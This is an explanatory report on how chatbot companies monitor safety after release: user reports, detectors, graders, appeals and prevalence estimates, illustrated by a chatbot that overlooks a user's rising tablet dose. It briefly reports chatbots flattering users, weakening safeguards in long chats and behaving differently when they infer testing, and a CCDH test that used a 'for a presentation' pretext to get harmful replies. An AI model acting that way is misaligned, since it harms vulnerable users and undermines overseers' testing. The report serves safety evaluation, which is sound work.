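# Reviewing chatbot safety after release: user reports, failed conversations and measures of improvement

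## How a chatbot is reviewed after release

In post-release review, a company finds out how its chatbot behaves with real users and corrects it when it behaves badly. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude consists of a large language model, which writes the replies, and the instructions, filters and screens the company adds. Before release, the company tests the model on prepared prompts. Afterwards, it can also draw on user complaints, automatic scans of conversations, experts who read some of those conversations in full, and outside sources such as press reports. The main concern is harm to people from the conversation itself, as when a reply helps someone injure themselves or reinforces a delusion.

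Much of the method for reviewing chatbots comes from older fields. The US Food and Drug Administration can require the maker of a high-risk medical device, such as an automated insulin delivery system, to keep collecting safety data after approval, as *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) notes. The practice of monitoring a running system and reconstructing what led to a failure comes from software engineering. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, describes software monitoring as the forerunner of AI monitoring, whose methods it finds still immature. AI also lacks the reporting institutions that aviation and drug safety have, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).

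The following conversation is invented, but it is close to a test case for a coaching chatbot described in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026). A man asks how to stay calm before a weekly meeting, and the chatbot suggests a breathing exercise. Later he mentions that his doctor has prescribed a tablet for anxiety, one a day. Then he says he took two on Tuesday and it helped. By the thirtieth message he is taking four on most days and will run out before the next refill. He asks how long before the meeting he should take them. The chatbot politely and accurately tells him how long tablets of that kind need to work. It never mentions the rising dose or suggests that he ring the doctor.

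### Why testing before release misses failures

Tests before release miss some failures partly because those failures are rare. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of prompts, while widely used models handle billions a day. Suppose that each response has the same small probability *p* of being harmful. The chance of at least one harmful response in *n* attempts is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in 100,000, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of finding at least one failure, while a billion responses would contain about 10,000. A model's output also varies from one attempt to the next, so one safe answer does not show that a prompt is safe. The model may refuse the same question nearly every time and still occasionally give a harmful reply.

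A larger test would help less than these figures suggest if its prompts differ from what people type. Developers write many test prompts by hand or choose them because they are difficult, so the test may leave out whole areas of ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) also note in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently.

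OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might give a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented. Tests that use single messages can't detect this. Testers can write longer conversations, but they have to guess how a real person would reach the dangerous point, and few would think of a man who begins by asking about a meeting.

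Users and their purposes also change after the tests are written. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that users were seeking deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier, and that the company had not made this use a primary focus. World events, new tools and the time of year also change the mix of conversations, so a test set that was representative in spring may no longer be representative in autumn.

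### What counts as a failure

A company has to distinguish model failures from misuse by users. The model fails when its response falls short of what the company intends, whatever the user's motives. Misuse is an attempt to get something from the product that its rules forbid, such as malware or help in planning an attack. The man with the tablets broke no rule, so his case is a model failure. If he had asked how many tablets would make a colleague drowsy without her noticing, that would have been misuse, and if the chatbot had told him, the model would also have failed.

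The distinction matters because the remedies differ. When a conversation shows a user planning to harm others, OpenAI sends it to a small team of reviewers who can ban the account. Banning the man would take away the chatbot, but he would still be taking four tablets a day.

Reviewers must also decide how much of a conversation to judge. If a reply told the man to double his dose, a reader could recognise the problem from that message alone. The example is a conversation-level failure, in which the harm is visible only across several messages. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) calls this "conversational risk accumulation", where every message passes a filter that scores messages one by one while the session as a whole becomes dangerous. The relevant messages may even be in different sessions. If the man had opened a new chat before asking about timing, that chat would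 have contained one ordinary question about medicine. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) addresses failures both within one session and across sessions.

### From a signal to a cause

The review cycle begins with collecting signals. A released chatbot's production traffic, meaning the real conversations people have with it, is far too large for anyone to read. Some signals come from people. A safety report is a message from a user or outsider telling the company that an output, or a use of the product, was harmful or broke the rules. Anthropic provides thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and a user safety email address, and has procedures for concerns that third parties refer to it. Other signals come from detectors, which companies often call classifiers. A detector is an automatic system that labels messages or conversations as possibly unsafe.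 It is usually a small model, or a larger one working from written instructions.

The man is unlikely to complain, since he got a helpful answer, but his sister might if she saw the screen. A detector that scores single messages could easily pass everything he wrote, while one that scores the whole conversation might catch the increase from one tablet to four.

Next the company selects conversations to read, starting with those that were reported or flagged. It makes sense to add unusually long ones and a random sample of the rest, much as clinicians do at Grow Therapy, the US mental health company that employs several members of Scult's research team. Without the random sample, reviewers would see mainly the kinds of failure that somebody had already thought to look for. The man's conversation might be selected for its length alone, but reviewers might not have access to it. For their research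 at OpenAI, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve models, and removed identifying details first.

A reviewer then reads the conversation and classifies it using a taxonomy, the company's written guide to the kinds of sensitive conversation and the desired and undesired responses in each. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes such guides for psychosis and mania, among other subjects. The reviewer may find that the guide covers overdose as a form of self-harm but not a patient who raises his own dose to get through the week. Clinicians then have to write the entry. They might decide that a good response would mention the increase without reproach and urge him to speak to the prescriber soon, without telling him to stop at once, which is dangerous with some drugs. They may well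 disagree about whether the chatbot should have mentioned the increase at the second tablet or the fourth.

Once the company has a written standard, it can use a grader, a model that scores a chatbot's responses against that standard, to assess more conversations than its staff could read. Detectors and graders often run on similar technology, but a detector finds the man's conversation, while a grader judges how the chatbot handled it. Together they allow the company to estimate prevalence, the share of messages, conversations or users in which something occurs. The company needs to state the unit every time, because the man counts as one user with one conversation but mentions his tablets in perhaps six messages out of thirty.

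Finding the cause is harder than finding the failure. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) discusses the same problem in AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with software tools. It explains that engineers need the complete record because a wrong decision at an early step may become visible only many steps later. The failure in the tablet conversation could have several causes. The model's training may have contained no example of a slowly rising dose, or may have rewarded agreeable answers too strongly. The message that gave the prescribed dose may have dropped out of the text that the model receives. Or a detector may have given the conversation a worrying score that was just below the level that triggers action.

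Engineers can test these explanations by regenerating the last reply several times with one thing changed. If the chatbot responds well when they supply the prescribed dose again, lost context is probably the cause. If it still gives only the timing, the training or the instructions are more likely to be the cause.

### What can be changed, and how fast

A company can intervene at seven points, and some interventions take much longer than others. The times below are rough and don't include the time the company takes to agree on what it wants.

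| Part | A possible change after the tablet conversation | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Train on conversations with slowly rising doses and reward replies that raise the matter | Weeks to months |
| System prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation) | Add an instruction about changes in medication | Hours |
| Memory | Keep the prescribed dose available later in the conversation, or in the next one | Days for a setting, months for a new system |
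| Detector threshold | Lower the score at which a conversation triggers a response | Hours to days |
| Routing | Hand the conversation to another model that deals better with such cases | Days to weeks, if that model exists |
| Product features | Show a notice with a link to a pharmacist or helpline | Weeks to months |
| Account action | None here; for misuse, a warning or a ban | Minutes once a reviewer has decided |

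Companies rarely publish how long their fixes take, and the best-documented cases come from OpenAI. After a faulty update to GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI changed the system prompt the same night it settled on a diagnosis. Fully rolling back to the earlier version took about another 24 hours. Retraining is slower. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year, and the two versions of its successor, GPT-5, that it compared on sensitive conversations are dated 15 August and 3 October 2025, seven weeks apart. In late August 2025, OpenAI had promised parental controls but not yet released them, and its October document *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) lists them as available.

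Quick fixes tend to affect harmless conversations as well as dangerous ones. A new line in the system prompt applies to every user, and could make the chatbot question people about ordinary things such as their vitamins. Lowering a detector's threshold catches more of the dangerous conversations (higher recall), but a larger share of the conversations it flags are false alarms (lower precision). This leads to more over-blocking, which means refusing, interrupting or escalating harmless conversations. One way to narrow a fix is to apply it only where a detector has fired. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes adding instructions to the system prompt during a conversation when a classifier detects a likely violation, and OpenAI routes the parts of conversations that show acute distress to a different model.

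Giving the model less of the earlier conversation may stop it from drifting towards the user's view, but in this case it would also remove the one fact, a tablet a day, that makes the later messages alarming. OpenAI has tried a narrower solution called safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs. The system keeps them for a limited time and uses them only where there is a serious concern. They currently cover self-harm and harm to others, so they might not cover the man's tablets.

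### Testing the change and measuring again

If the company decides to retrain the model and add a line to the system prompt in the meantime, it first runs an offline evaluation. This tests the chatbot on a fixed or simulated set of conversations, away from live users. Testers can remove the man's details from his conversation and write variations on it, with another drug, a slower increase, or a dose mentioned only in passing. The set also needs similar but harmless cases, such as a patient whose doctor ordered the increase, because a chatbot that lectured every user would score perfectly on the dangerous cases alone. A grader marks the replies, and clinicians check a sample of its marks. When testers build the set from hard real cases, the evaluation is called a challenging-prompt test, and its error rate is a poor guide to how often the chatbot fails in ordinary use.

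Companies usually release a new version in stages. In an A/B test, randomly chosen users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. This shows whether the change causes common problems, but it can easily miss rare ones. If one conversation in 100,000 involves a patient raising his own dose, a trial of 50,000 conversations will more likely than not include none. The company therefore needs to keep the old version ready for a rollback after the wider release.

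The last step is to measure again on fresh production traffic, using the same grader and definitions as before. OpenAI's five-step version of the cycle also ends with measuring again, and OpenAI warns that its figures may stop being comparable as its taxonomies and methods change. In the tablet case, reviewers need to track separately how often users disclose a rising dose and how often the chatbot responds badly when they do, because a fall in either could reduce the total number of bad responses. Users may also adapt to the repair. If the new version urges the man to call his doctor in every reply, he may stop mentioning the tablets, which would lower the count of bad responses without lowering his dose.

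## What users report and what they leave unreported

Someone who thinks a chatbot has done harm can press a button under the reply, fill in a form or write to the company. A user whose account has been banned can also appeal. Some of these channels give the company the whole conversation, while others give it only what the sender thinks to include.

### Ratings and the conversations attached to them

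OpenAI tells ChatGPT users to report a safety problem by tapping the thumbs-down under a reply, tapping "Select an issue", choosing "Safety or Legal concern" and following the prompts. Claude's thumbs-down button also opens a reporting process, according to Anthropic's *Report a concern*. If a user taps thumbs-down without giving a reason, the company has to guess whether the reply was dangerous, factually wrong or just too long.

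Rating a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down also shares the conversation with the developer. ChatGPT users can opt out of having their conversations used for training, but if they rate a reply, OpenAI may still train on that entire conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar policy. Anthropic stores the whole conversation and the user's style settings, and may use the conversation for research and training. It leaves out files in connected services such as Google Drive unless the user has copied their contents into the chat.

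When a user sends feedback on Gemini, Google's chatbot, Google collects more than the rated conversation. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* explains that if the user has turned off the setting that saves chats, Google still receives the last 24 hours of chats, including any uploads and data from connected apps.

The companies also differ in who reads feedback and how long they keep it. The terms in the table come from Google's notice, OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*.

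| Company | What comes with feedback | Who reads it | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The entire conversation | Automated systems and a trained team, for reports of problematic content | No period given in its article on training data |
| Anthropic | The entire conversation, without the user's ID | Staff, who otherwise may open chats only to enforce the usage rules | 5 years |
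| Google | The last 24 hours of chats, if the user has turned off saving | Specially trained teams | Up to 3 years, disconnected from the user's account |

Retention periods affect what reviewers can check later. Anthropic normally keeps a chat that its automated systems flag as a violation for up to two years, and the scores those systems gave it for up to seven years. After three years, a reviewer with a better grader could still rescore a conversation that a user had rated, but might have only the old score for a flagged one.

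Anthropic does not combine feedback with the user's other conversations. That protects people who report something painful, but it also hides failures that build up over several sessions. If the man with the tablets asked about timing in a new chat and pressed thumbs-down there, reviewers at Anthropic would not see his earlier messages. Reviewers at Google might see his other chats from that day, but not the prescribed dose he mentioned weeks before.

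Other companies give less detail. According to Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023), both people and automated systems review interactions with its AI features. Naidu's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (2025) notes that Facebook's privacy policy of December 2025 covers the feedback users give to Meta's AI. Anyone who reports harmful content to Mistral AI must grant the company a worldwide right to access the reported input and output and use them to improve its services, according to its page *How can I report harmful or illegal content?*. Character.AI, where users chat with invented characters, has pages on content moderation, teen safety and parental controls, which Australia's eSafety Commissioner lists in its guide to the service.

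### Forms, emails and legal notices

Report forms work best for content that someone has shared. OpenAI uses its *Report Content* form to ask for the material's web address, if it has one, and whether the sender believes the material is illegal. According to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*, people can report a shared ChatGPT conversation without signing in. Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* describes a report button on shared Claude conversations. In these cases the reviewer can open the page the reporter saw. A private conversation has no public address, so the reporter has to describe it or copy parts of it.

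Smaller developers must offer some form of reporting if they distribute their apps through Google Play, the main app store for Android phones. Under Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy, apps that generate content with AI must let users report offensive content without leaving the app, and developers should use the reports to improve their filtering and moderation. The policy sets no deadline for reading reports and does not require developers to publish how many they receive. Because its reporting requirement is for offensive content, it may not cover responses like the answer about the tablets, which was polite.

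An email can include details that a form has no box for, such as what happened to the user afterwards. Anthropic asks people who write to its safety address to give enough detail for staff to replicate the problem. It also invites complaints about safety measures that get in users' way, so emails can reveal over-blocking. But staff need most of the conversation to replicate a conversation-level failure. If the man's sister emailed only his last question, staff who tried it on Claude would get an accurate answer about timing and could reasonably conclude that nothing was wrong.

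Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on how online services handle illegal and harmful content, people can send a company formal notices about content they consider illegal. So can "trusted flaggers", organisations approved by national regulators. According to OpenAI's report for 2024, the company first checks the content against its own policies. If the content passes and the sender has alleged a breach of the law, the company then checks it against the law. The reply to the man would almost certainly pass both checks.

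In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested how OpenAI responds to reports from the EU. Its researchers set up an account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about suicide and self-harm and one about eating disorders. When ChatGPT did not readily comply, they sometimes said the material was for a presentation. They then reported the 20 most harmful replies separately through the web form and monitored the girl's inbox for two weeks. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content*, they received one answer, after seven days, and it did not identify the report it concerned.

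This was a small test, with one account and one batch of reports. It measured how often OpenAI replied, but not whether anyone read the reports or changed the model because of them. In *Transparency & content moderation*, OpenAI commits to telling people "as appropriate" whether it has acted on a report. Even if staff read all 20 reports, a real user who heard nothing back would have little reason to fill in the form again.

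### Bans, appeals and the European figures

Appeals come from people who think the company was too strict. OpenAI accepts them by email or through its support service, and a member of staff reviews appeals against terminated accounts. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. That is roughly one appeal for every 29 bans, and about 10.6% of appeals succeeded.

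If the same percentage of all bans were mistaken, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in six months. The real number is probably lower, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. It is probably higher than 42,000, because some people who were wrongly banned never appeal. Neither figure measures how well Anthropic detects harmful conversations, because some bans were for other reasons, such as using Claude from a country where the company doesn't offer it.

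More than nine in ten bans led to no appeal, even though losing an account is hard to overlook. Many of the accounts may have belonged to spammers who simply opened new ones. Still, someone who has only received a bad reply has less reason to complain than someone who can no longer log in.

The yearly reports that companies publish under the Digital Services Act cover content moderation in the EU, such as removing content and restricting accounts, and were not designed to measure the quality of a chatbot's replies. OpenAI's report for 2025 covers ChatGPT, its web search, the customised versions of ChatGPT called GPTs, a developer forum and the video generator Sora 1, according to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. For ChatGPT, its report for 2024 covered only account terminations and the moderation of particular features. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services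 Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and leaves out the parts of Claude.ai that fall outside the act.

OpenAI received no orders from EU member states under the act in 2025, and none to remove content or provide information in 2024. It publishes its counts of notices, actions and complaints in separate spreadsheets, but its counting rules make them a poor guide to how often the chatbot fails. It sorts notices by what the sender alleged, even if reviewers found a different violation or none. If it removes a piece of content and also closes the account, it counts two actions. It lists warnings to users under the heading for suspensions. For each broad category, it gives the median of the subcategories' median response times, regardless of how many reports each subcategory received.

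The companies also differ greatly in their number of users. ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to 30 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Anthropic calculated that its services had well below 45 million in the six months to 31 October 2025, according to its *Designated point of contact for users in the EU*. If OpenAI received more notices than Anthropic, that could easily reflect its larger number of users.

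### How reports can rise while failures fall

A failure leads to a report only if someone notices it and then takes the trouble to report it:

reports = failures × share noticed × share of those reported

Suppose a chatbot fails 10,000 times in a month, users notice 30% of the failures, and they report 2% of the ones they notice. The company receives 10,000 × 0.30 × 0.02 = 60 reports. It then retrains the model, which halves the failures, and makes the report button easier to see, which raises the reporting share to 5%. The next month brings 5,000 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 75 reports, a quarter more than before, although the chatbot fails half as often. If failures had instead doubled to 20,000 and a form that was harder to use had cut the reporting share to 0.5%, the company would have received only 30 reports and might have thought the chatbot was getting safer.

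The formula assumes that every report concerns a real failure. Some don't, and OpenAI closes reports without action when its reviewers find no violation. A press story about chatbots could therefore prompt more reports, including more unfounded ones, without any change in the model.

The shares of failures that users notice and report also differ by kind of failure, so reports misrepresent which problems are common. For example, if a chatbot gave 1,000 insulting replies, and users noticed 90% of them and reported 5% of those they noticed, the company would get 45 reports. If it also gave 9,000 flattering replies that encouraged a bad decision, and users noticed 5% and reported 1% of those, the company would get only four or five. Insults would make up a tenth of the failures but about nine-tenths of the reports, and a team that set its priorities by complaints would work on the less common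 problem.

To estimate how many failures go unreported, a company can have reviewers look for failures in a random sample of conversations and then check which ones users reported. The sample must be large. In the first month of the example, only 0.6% of failures led to a report, so reviewers who found 200 failures would expect about one to have a matching report. They would need to find thousands of failures to tell a real change in reporting from chance. They would also need a way to link each report to its conversation, which is harder for emails and for feedback without a user ID.

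### Who stays silent

People who enjoy flattery are unlikely to report it, because it looks like good advice to them. They may even press thumbs-up, and if the company trains the model on ratings, it risks rewarding the model for flattery. Delusions can make the problem worse. If a woman believes that her neighbours are sending her coded messages and her chatbot agrees, she will probably regard the first reply that doubts this as the failure. Complaints could therefore increase after the company fixes the model. Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to push back more against users, and found in testing that this could sometimes feel excessive to them.

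People in crisis may recognise a dangerous reply and still not report it. They would have to work through a menu when they can barely cope, and give the company permission to use everything they have just confided. The more private the conversation, the more reason they have not to report it. Teenagers who use Claude also risk losing access, since Anthropic requires users to be at least 18 and disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. Some people do share such conversations, and Anthropic has used a number of them, without names, to test newer models. But people who report may differ from people who don't, and a company can't learn how they differ from the reports alone.

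Some users describe harm in public instead. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from two communities on the discussion site Reddit, one about the dangers of AI and one about chatbot addiction. With the help of language models, they gave each post a single main theme. Dependence and the displacement of relationships accounted for 176 posts, relapse and recovery for 153, and coping strategies for 72. Only 56 were mainly about mental-health harms and harmful outputs. (The study's percentages imply a base of about 1,185 posts for these counts, roughly half the collection.)

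A habit that grows over months is hard to report with a button attached to a single reply. One person in the study described being addicted to AI for about a year, then receiving a message from the bot so "gross and triggering" that it caused guilt and shame, and perhaps a decision to stop. If this person had reported the message, the company might have corrected its wording without learning about the addiction.

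These posts can't be used to estimate how common dependence is. People who join a group about chatbot addiction already believe or suspect they have a problem, and Reddit gives no information about their age or background. But Zhu and colleagues point out that anonymity probably makes people franker than they would be in a survey or an interview. They may also be franker than they would be on a company's form, though the study did not test this.

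Relatives can report things that neither the user nor the conversation reveals. The man's sister might know that he sleeps through the afternoon, has stopped seeing his friends, or runs out of tablets a week early. Relatives also notice gradual changes that the user has got used to.

Her report would be hard to act on. She has probably seen little of the conversation and may know nothing about his account beyond his name. Staff could not discuss the chats with her without revealing what he wrote in confidence. She might also be wrong about the cause, if his trouble with the tablets began before he used the chatbot.

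Companies may also restrict who can make a request on another person's behalf. When a parent asks Meta to remove a photo or video that violates the privacy of a child aged 13 to 17, Meta generally refuses and suggests that the parent help the teenager make the request, according to Meta's *Report a photo or video that violates your privacy*. That makes some sense for a photo the teenager knows about and dislikes, but it would work badly for a chatbot conversation the teenager wants to continue.

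Reviewers could still use the sister's email without finding her brother's account. She described a dose that rose over several weeks while the chatbot kept answering questions about it, and they can look for the same pattern in other people's conversations.

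## Automatic detection of unsafe conversations

A company needs a detector to look for the sister's pattern in other people's conversations, and it needs to know how often the detector is wrong. Nearly all conversations are safe, so even if the detector wrongly flags only a small share of them, those false alarms can outnumber the unsafe conversations.

### From a score to a flag

A detector reads a single message, a message with the few before it, or a whole conversation. It returns a score, often between 0 and 1, for each kind of harm it covers. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early detector at OpenAI, a small GPT model that gave eight separate scores, including one for self-harm. A larger model that follows written instructions costs more per message, but engineers can change the instructions without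 retraining the model.

A detector raises a flag when its score passes a threshold. Suppose one detector scores each of the man's messages about his tablets between 0.05 and 0.2, and another scores the whole conversation at 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, only the second detector raises a flag, and with a threshold of 0.7, neither does. Engineers can't assume that a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance that the conversation is unsafe unless they have checked the scores against conversations that people labelled.

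Some services use two detectors in a row. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes this setup in Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of the researchers work. The first detector turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and flags anything that might concern suicide or self-harm. A slower language model then checks the flagged messages to remove false alarms. If it confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns.

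### What follows a flag

Anthropic runs a self-harm detector on active Claude.ai conversations. When it flags one, the user sees a banner with ways to reach a helpline or chat with a trained person. ThroughLine, a company whose network covers more than 170 countries, supplies these resources. The detector also looks for fiction centred on suicide and, according to Anthropic's self-harm protocol, requests for advice on helping someone else. Showing the banner to a novelist writing about suicide is therefore not a false alarm by Anthropic's definition, though the novelist may consider it one.

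Anthropic writes that it regularly evaluates and updates its detection, but gives no error rates for it in either document. Common Sense Media (2026), a US organisation that reviews technology for families, tested Claude with accounts representing teenagers. Crisis resources appeared when testers signalled self-harm, and Claude did not drop the concern when they changed the subject. These results are good evidence about clear signals but weaker evidence about indirect ones, and they do not show how often the banner appears needlessly.

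A detector can also stop a reply from reaching the user. OpenAI automatically blocks responses that its classifiers identify as breaking the model's safety training. In August 2025 the company acknowledged that some content had got through, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity, and said it was adjusting the thresholds.

Other flags lead to human review. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user name someone for ChatGPT to alert if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. After a flag, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. A small trained team then reviews the situation, aiming to finish in under an hour. If the team agrees that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message that includes none of the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, reviewers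 read a conversation for this purpose only if ChatGPT has warned the user. Because a false alarm lets a stranger read something private, it makes sense to set a higher threshold for review than for a banner.

OpenAI uses a model trained for safety reasoning to write safety summaries, which carry earlier warning signs into later conversations. It tested its 2026 updates, including the summaries, on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across several conversations, with the model GPT-5.5 Instant, they improved by 39% and 52% respectively.

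OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, but safe responses can't exceed 100%. If the 50% improvement was relative, at most two-thirds of the responses in the long suicide and self-harm tests were safe before. If OpenAI meant percentage points, at most half were. OpenAI had chosen difficult cases for these tests.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake in a summary could affect how ChatGPT responds to the user in later conversations. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

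### Precision, recall and rare events

Recall is the share of unsafe conversations that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe. A detector can have high recall but very low precision if unsafe conversations are rare.

Suppose people have 1,000,000 conversations with a chatbot, of which 500 are unsafe. The detector flags 90% of the unsafe ones and 0.5% of the safe ones.

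| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 4,998 | 5,448 |
| Passed | 50 | 994,502 | 994,552 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 5,448 flagged conversations, 450 are unsafe, a precision of about 8%, so reviewers would read about twelve flagged conversations for each unsafe one. If 50,000 of the million conversations were unsafe, the same detector would have a precision of about 90%. OpenAI compares this to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

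Overall accuracy is a poor measure here. The detector in the example labels 99.5% of conversations correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would get 99.95% right.

A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but also catch fewer unsafe conversations. *ExpGuard* (2026) compares open detectors at thresholds that flag 1% of harmless text, twice the false-alarm rate in the example. At that setting, Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught 35.5% of harmful prompts about finance, medicine and law, and 21.4% of the medical ones. A company that used it to look for patients raising their own doses might miss most of them.

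Stamatis and colleagues measured what Ash's detector missed in 20,000 real conversations from users who had consented. They ran a second detector over each conversation four times, and psychologists read the conversations that it flagged but Ash's detector did not. For the September 2025 batch, one flag in four runs was enough for a conversation to be reviewed. The psychologists read 276 and found a real risk in 45, or 16%. For December, the researchers required three flags in four runs, and the psychologists found a real risk in 35 of 68, or 51%. The stricter rule left them far fewer false alarms to read, but it may also have missed real cases.

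In 77 of the 80 sessions that Ash's detector missed, the chatbot itself had given crisis resources. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the chatbot helped the user until the urge passed but didn't mention a helpline, and the user left a grateful comment. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that the sample of 20,000 contained at least three such sessions and may have contained more, because the psychologists read only a small, preselected part of it.

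### Correcting the flagged rate

In the example, the detector flags about 0.54% of conversations, although only 0.05% are unsafe. A company that reported the flagged rate as prevalence would overstate the problem more than tenfold. Epidemiologists have a correction for this, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges from the two sources of flags, real cases and false alarms:

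flagged rate = recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)

The false-alarm rate is the share of safe conversations that the detector flags. Solving for prevalence gives:

prevalence = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

With the numbers above, this is (0.54475% − 0.5%) ÷ (90% − 0.5%) = 0.05%, or 500 conversations in a million.

The company has to estimate recall and the false-alarm rate from conversations that both people and the detector have labelled. Suppose the company estimates from its sample that the detector passes only 99.45% of safe conversations. The same flagged rate now gives (0.54475% − 0.55%) ÷ (90% − 0.55%), or about minus 59 unsafe conversations in a million. If it estimates 99.55%, the result is about 1,058. An error in recall changes the result much less. If the company estimates recall at 80% instead of 90%, the result rises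 only from 500 to about 563.

The company would need labels for about 76,000 safe conversations to measure the false-alarm rate to within 0.05 percentage points. With 10,000, the margin of error would be about 0.14 points, nearly three times the prevalence the company wants to estimate.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the formula to compare reviews of scientific papers and sets negative estimates to zero. For a chatbot, such a zero would mean that the detector was too imprecise to measure the problem, but readers could easily take it to mean that there were no unsafe conversations. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction is also unstable when recall is only slightly higher than the false-alarm rate, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

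The correction for detector errors is more reliable when the event is common. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, a detector flagged 26.1% of the add-ons, and the corrected estimate was 26.5%.

A low flag rate can also mislead. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns in agents that carry out transactions. In one batch the judge flagged nothing although there were failures, so no formula could recover the prevalence of failures from its flags.

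Pinterest has dealt with these problems every day for more than a year. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain how the company estimates the share of views that go to prohibited content. They calculate that if prevalence and the false-alarm rate are both 0.1%, about half of all flags are false. They apply the correction when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. They estimate the error rates from a random sample of the same traffic. When the measured prevalence suddenly rises, they relabel the sampled items and have experts check the most influential ones before accepting the rise as real.

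Dobi and colleagues sample more of the content that looks risky, which yields 6 to 11 times as many violations for the same amount of labelling. To keep their estimate of prevalence unbiased, they give less weight to items that were more likely to be selected. They found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed user reports, as one would expect if people report some problems much more readily than others.

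For a chatbot, prevalence may be easier to estimate from precision. It equals the flagged rate times precision, divided by recall. If reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen flagged conversations and find 83 unsafe ones, the estimate is about 500 in a million, give or take 100, provided that the company knows the recall. Recall is harder to measure. In the example, only about one in 20,000 unflagged conversations is unsafe, so reviewers would have to read about 20,000 of them to find one that the detector missed.

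### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often three kinds of distress appear in ChatGPT conversations.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
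| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports the first two user figures as 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI called its estimates initial and warned that they might change materially. Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together. The figures also describe only what users write, so a person who shows these signs may still get a good reply. OpenAI reported separately that its October update had improved the replies.

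The announcement includes no recall, false-alarm rate or margin of error, and OpenAI did not say whether it had corrected the estimates for detector error. The next table shows how many people the 0.07% could represent if it is the share of users the detector flagged, with no correction for its errors, assuming 800 million weekly users.

| False alarms per 10,000 users without signs | If recall is 90% | If recall is 50% |
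|---|---|---|
| 0 | 622,000 | 1,120,000 |
| 3.5 | 311,000 | 560,000 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |

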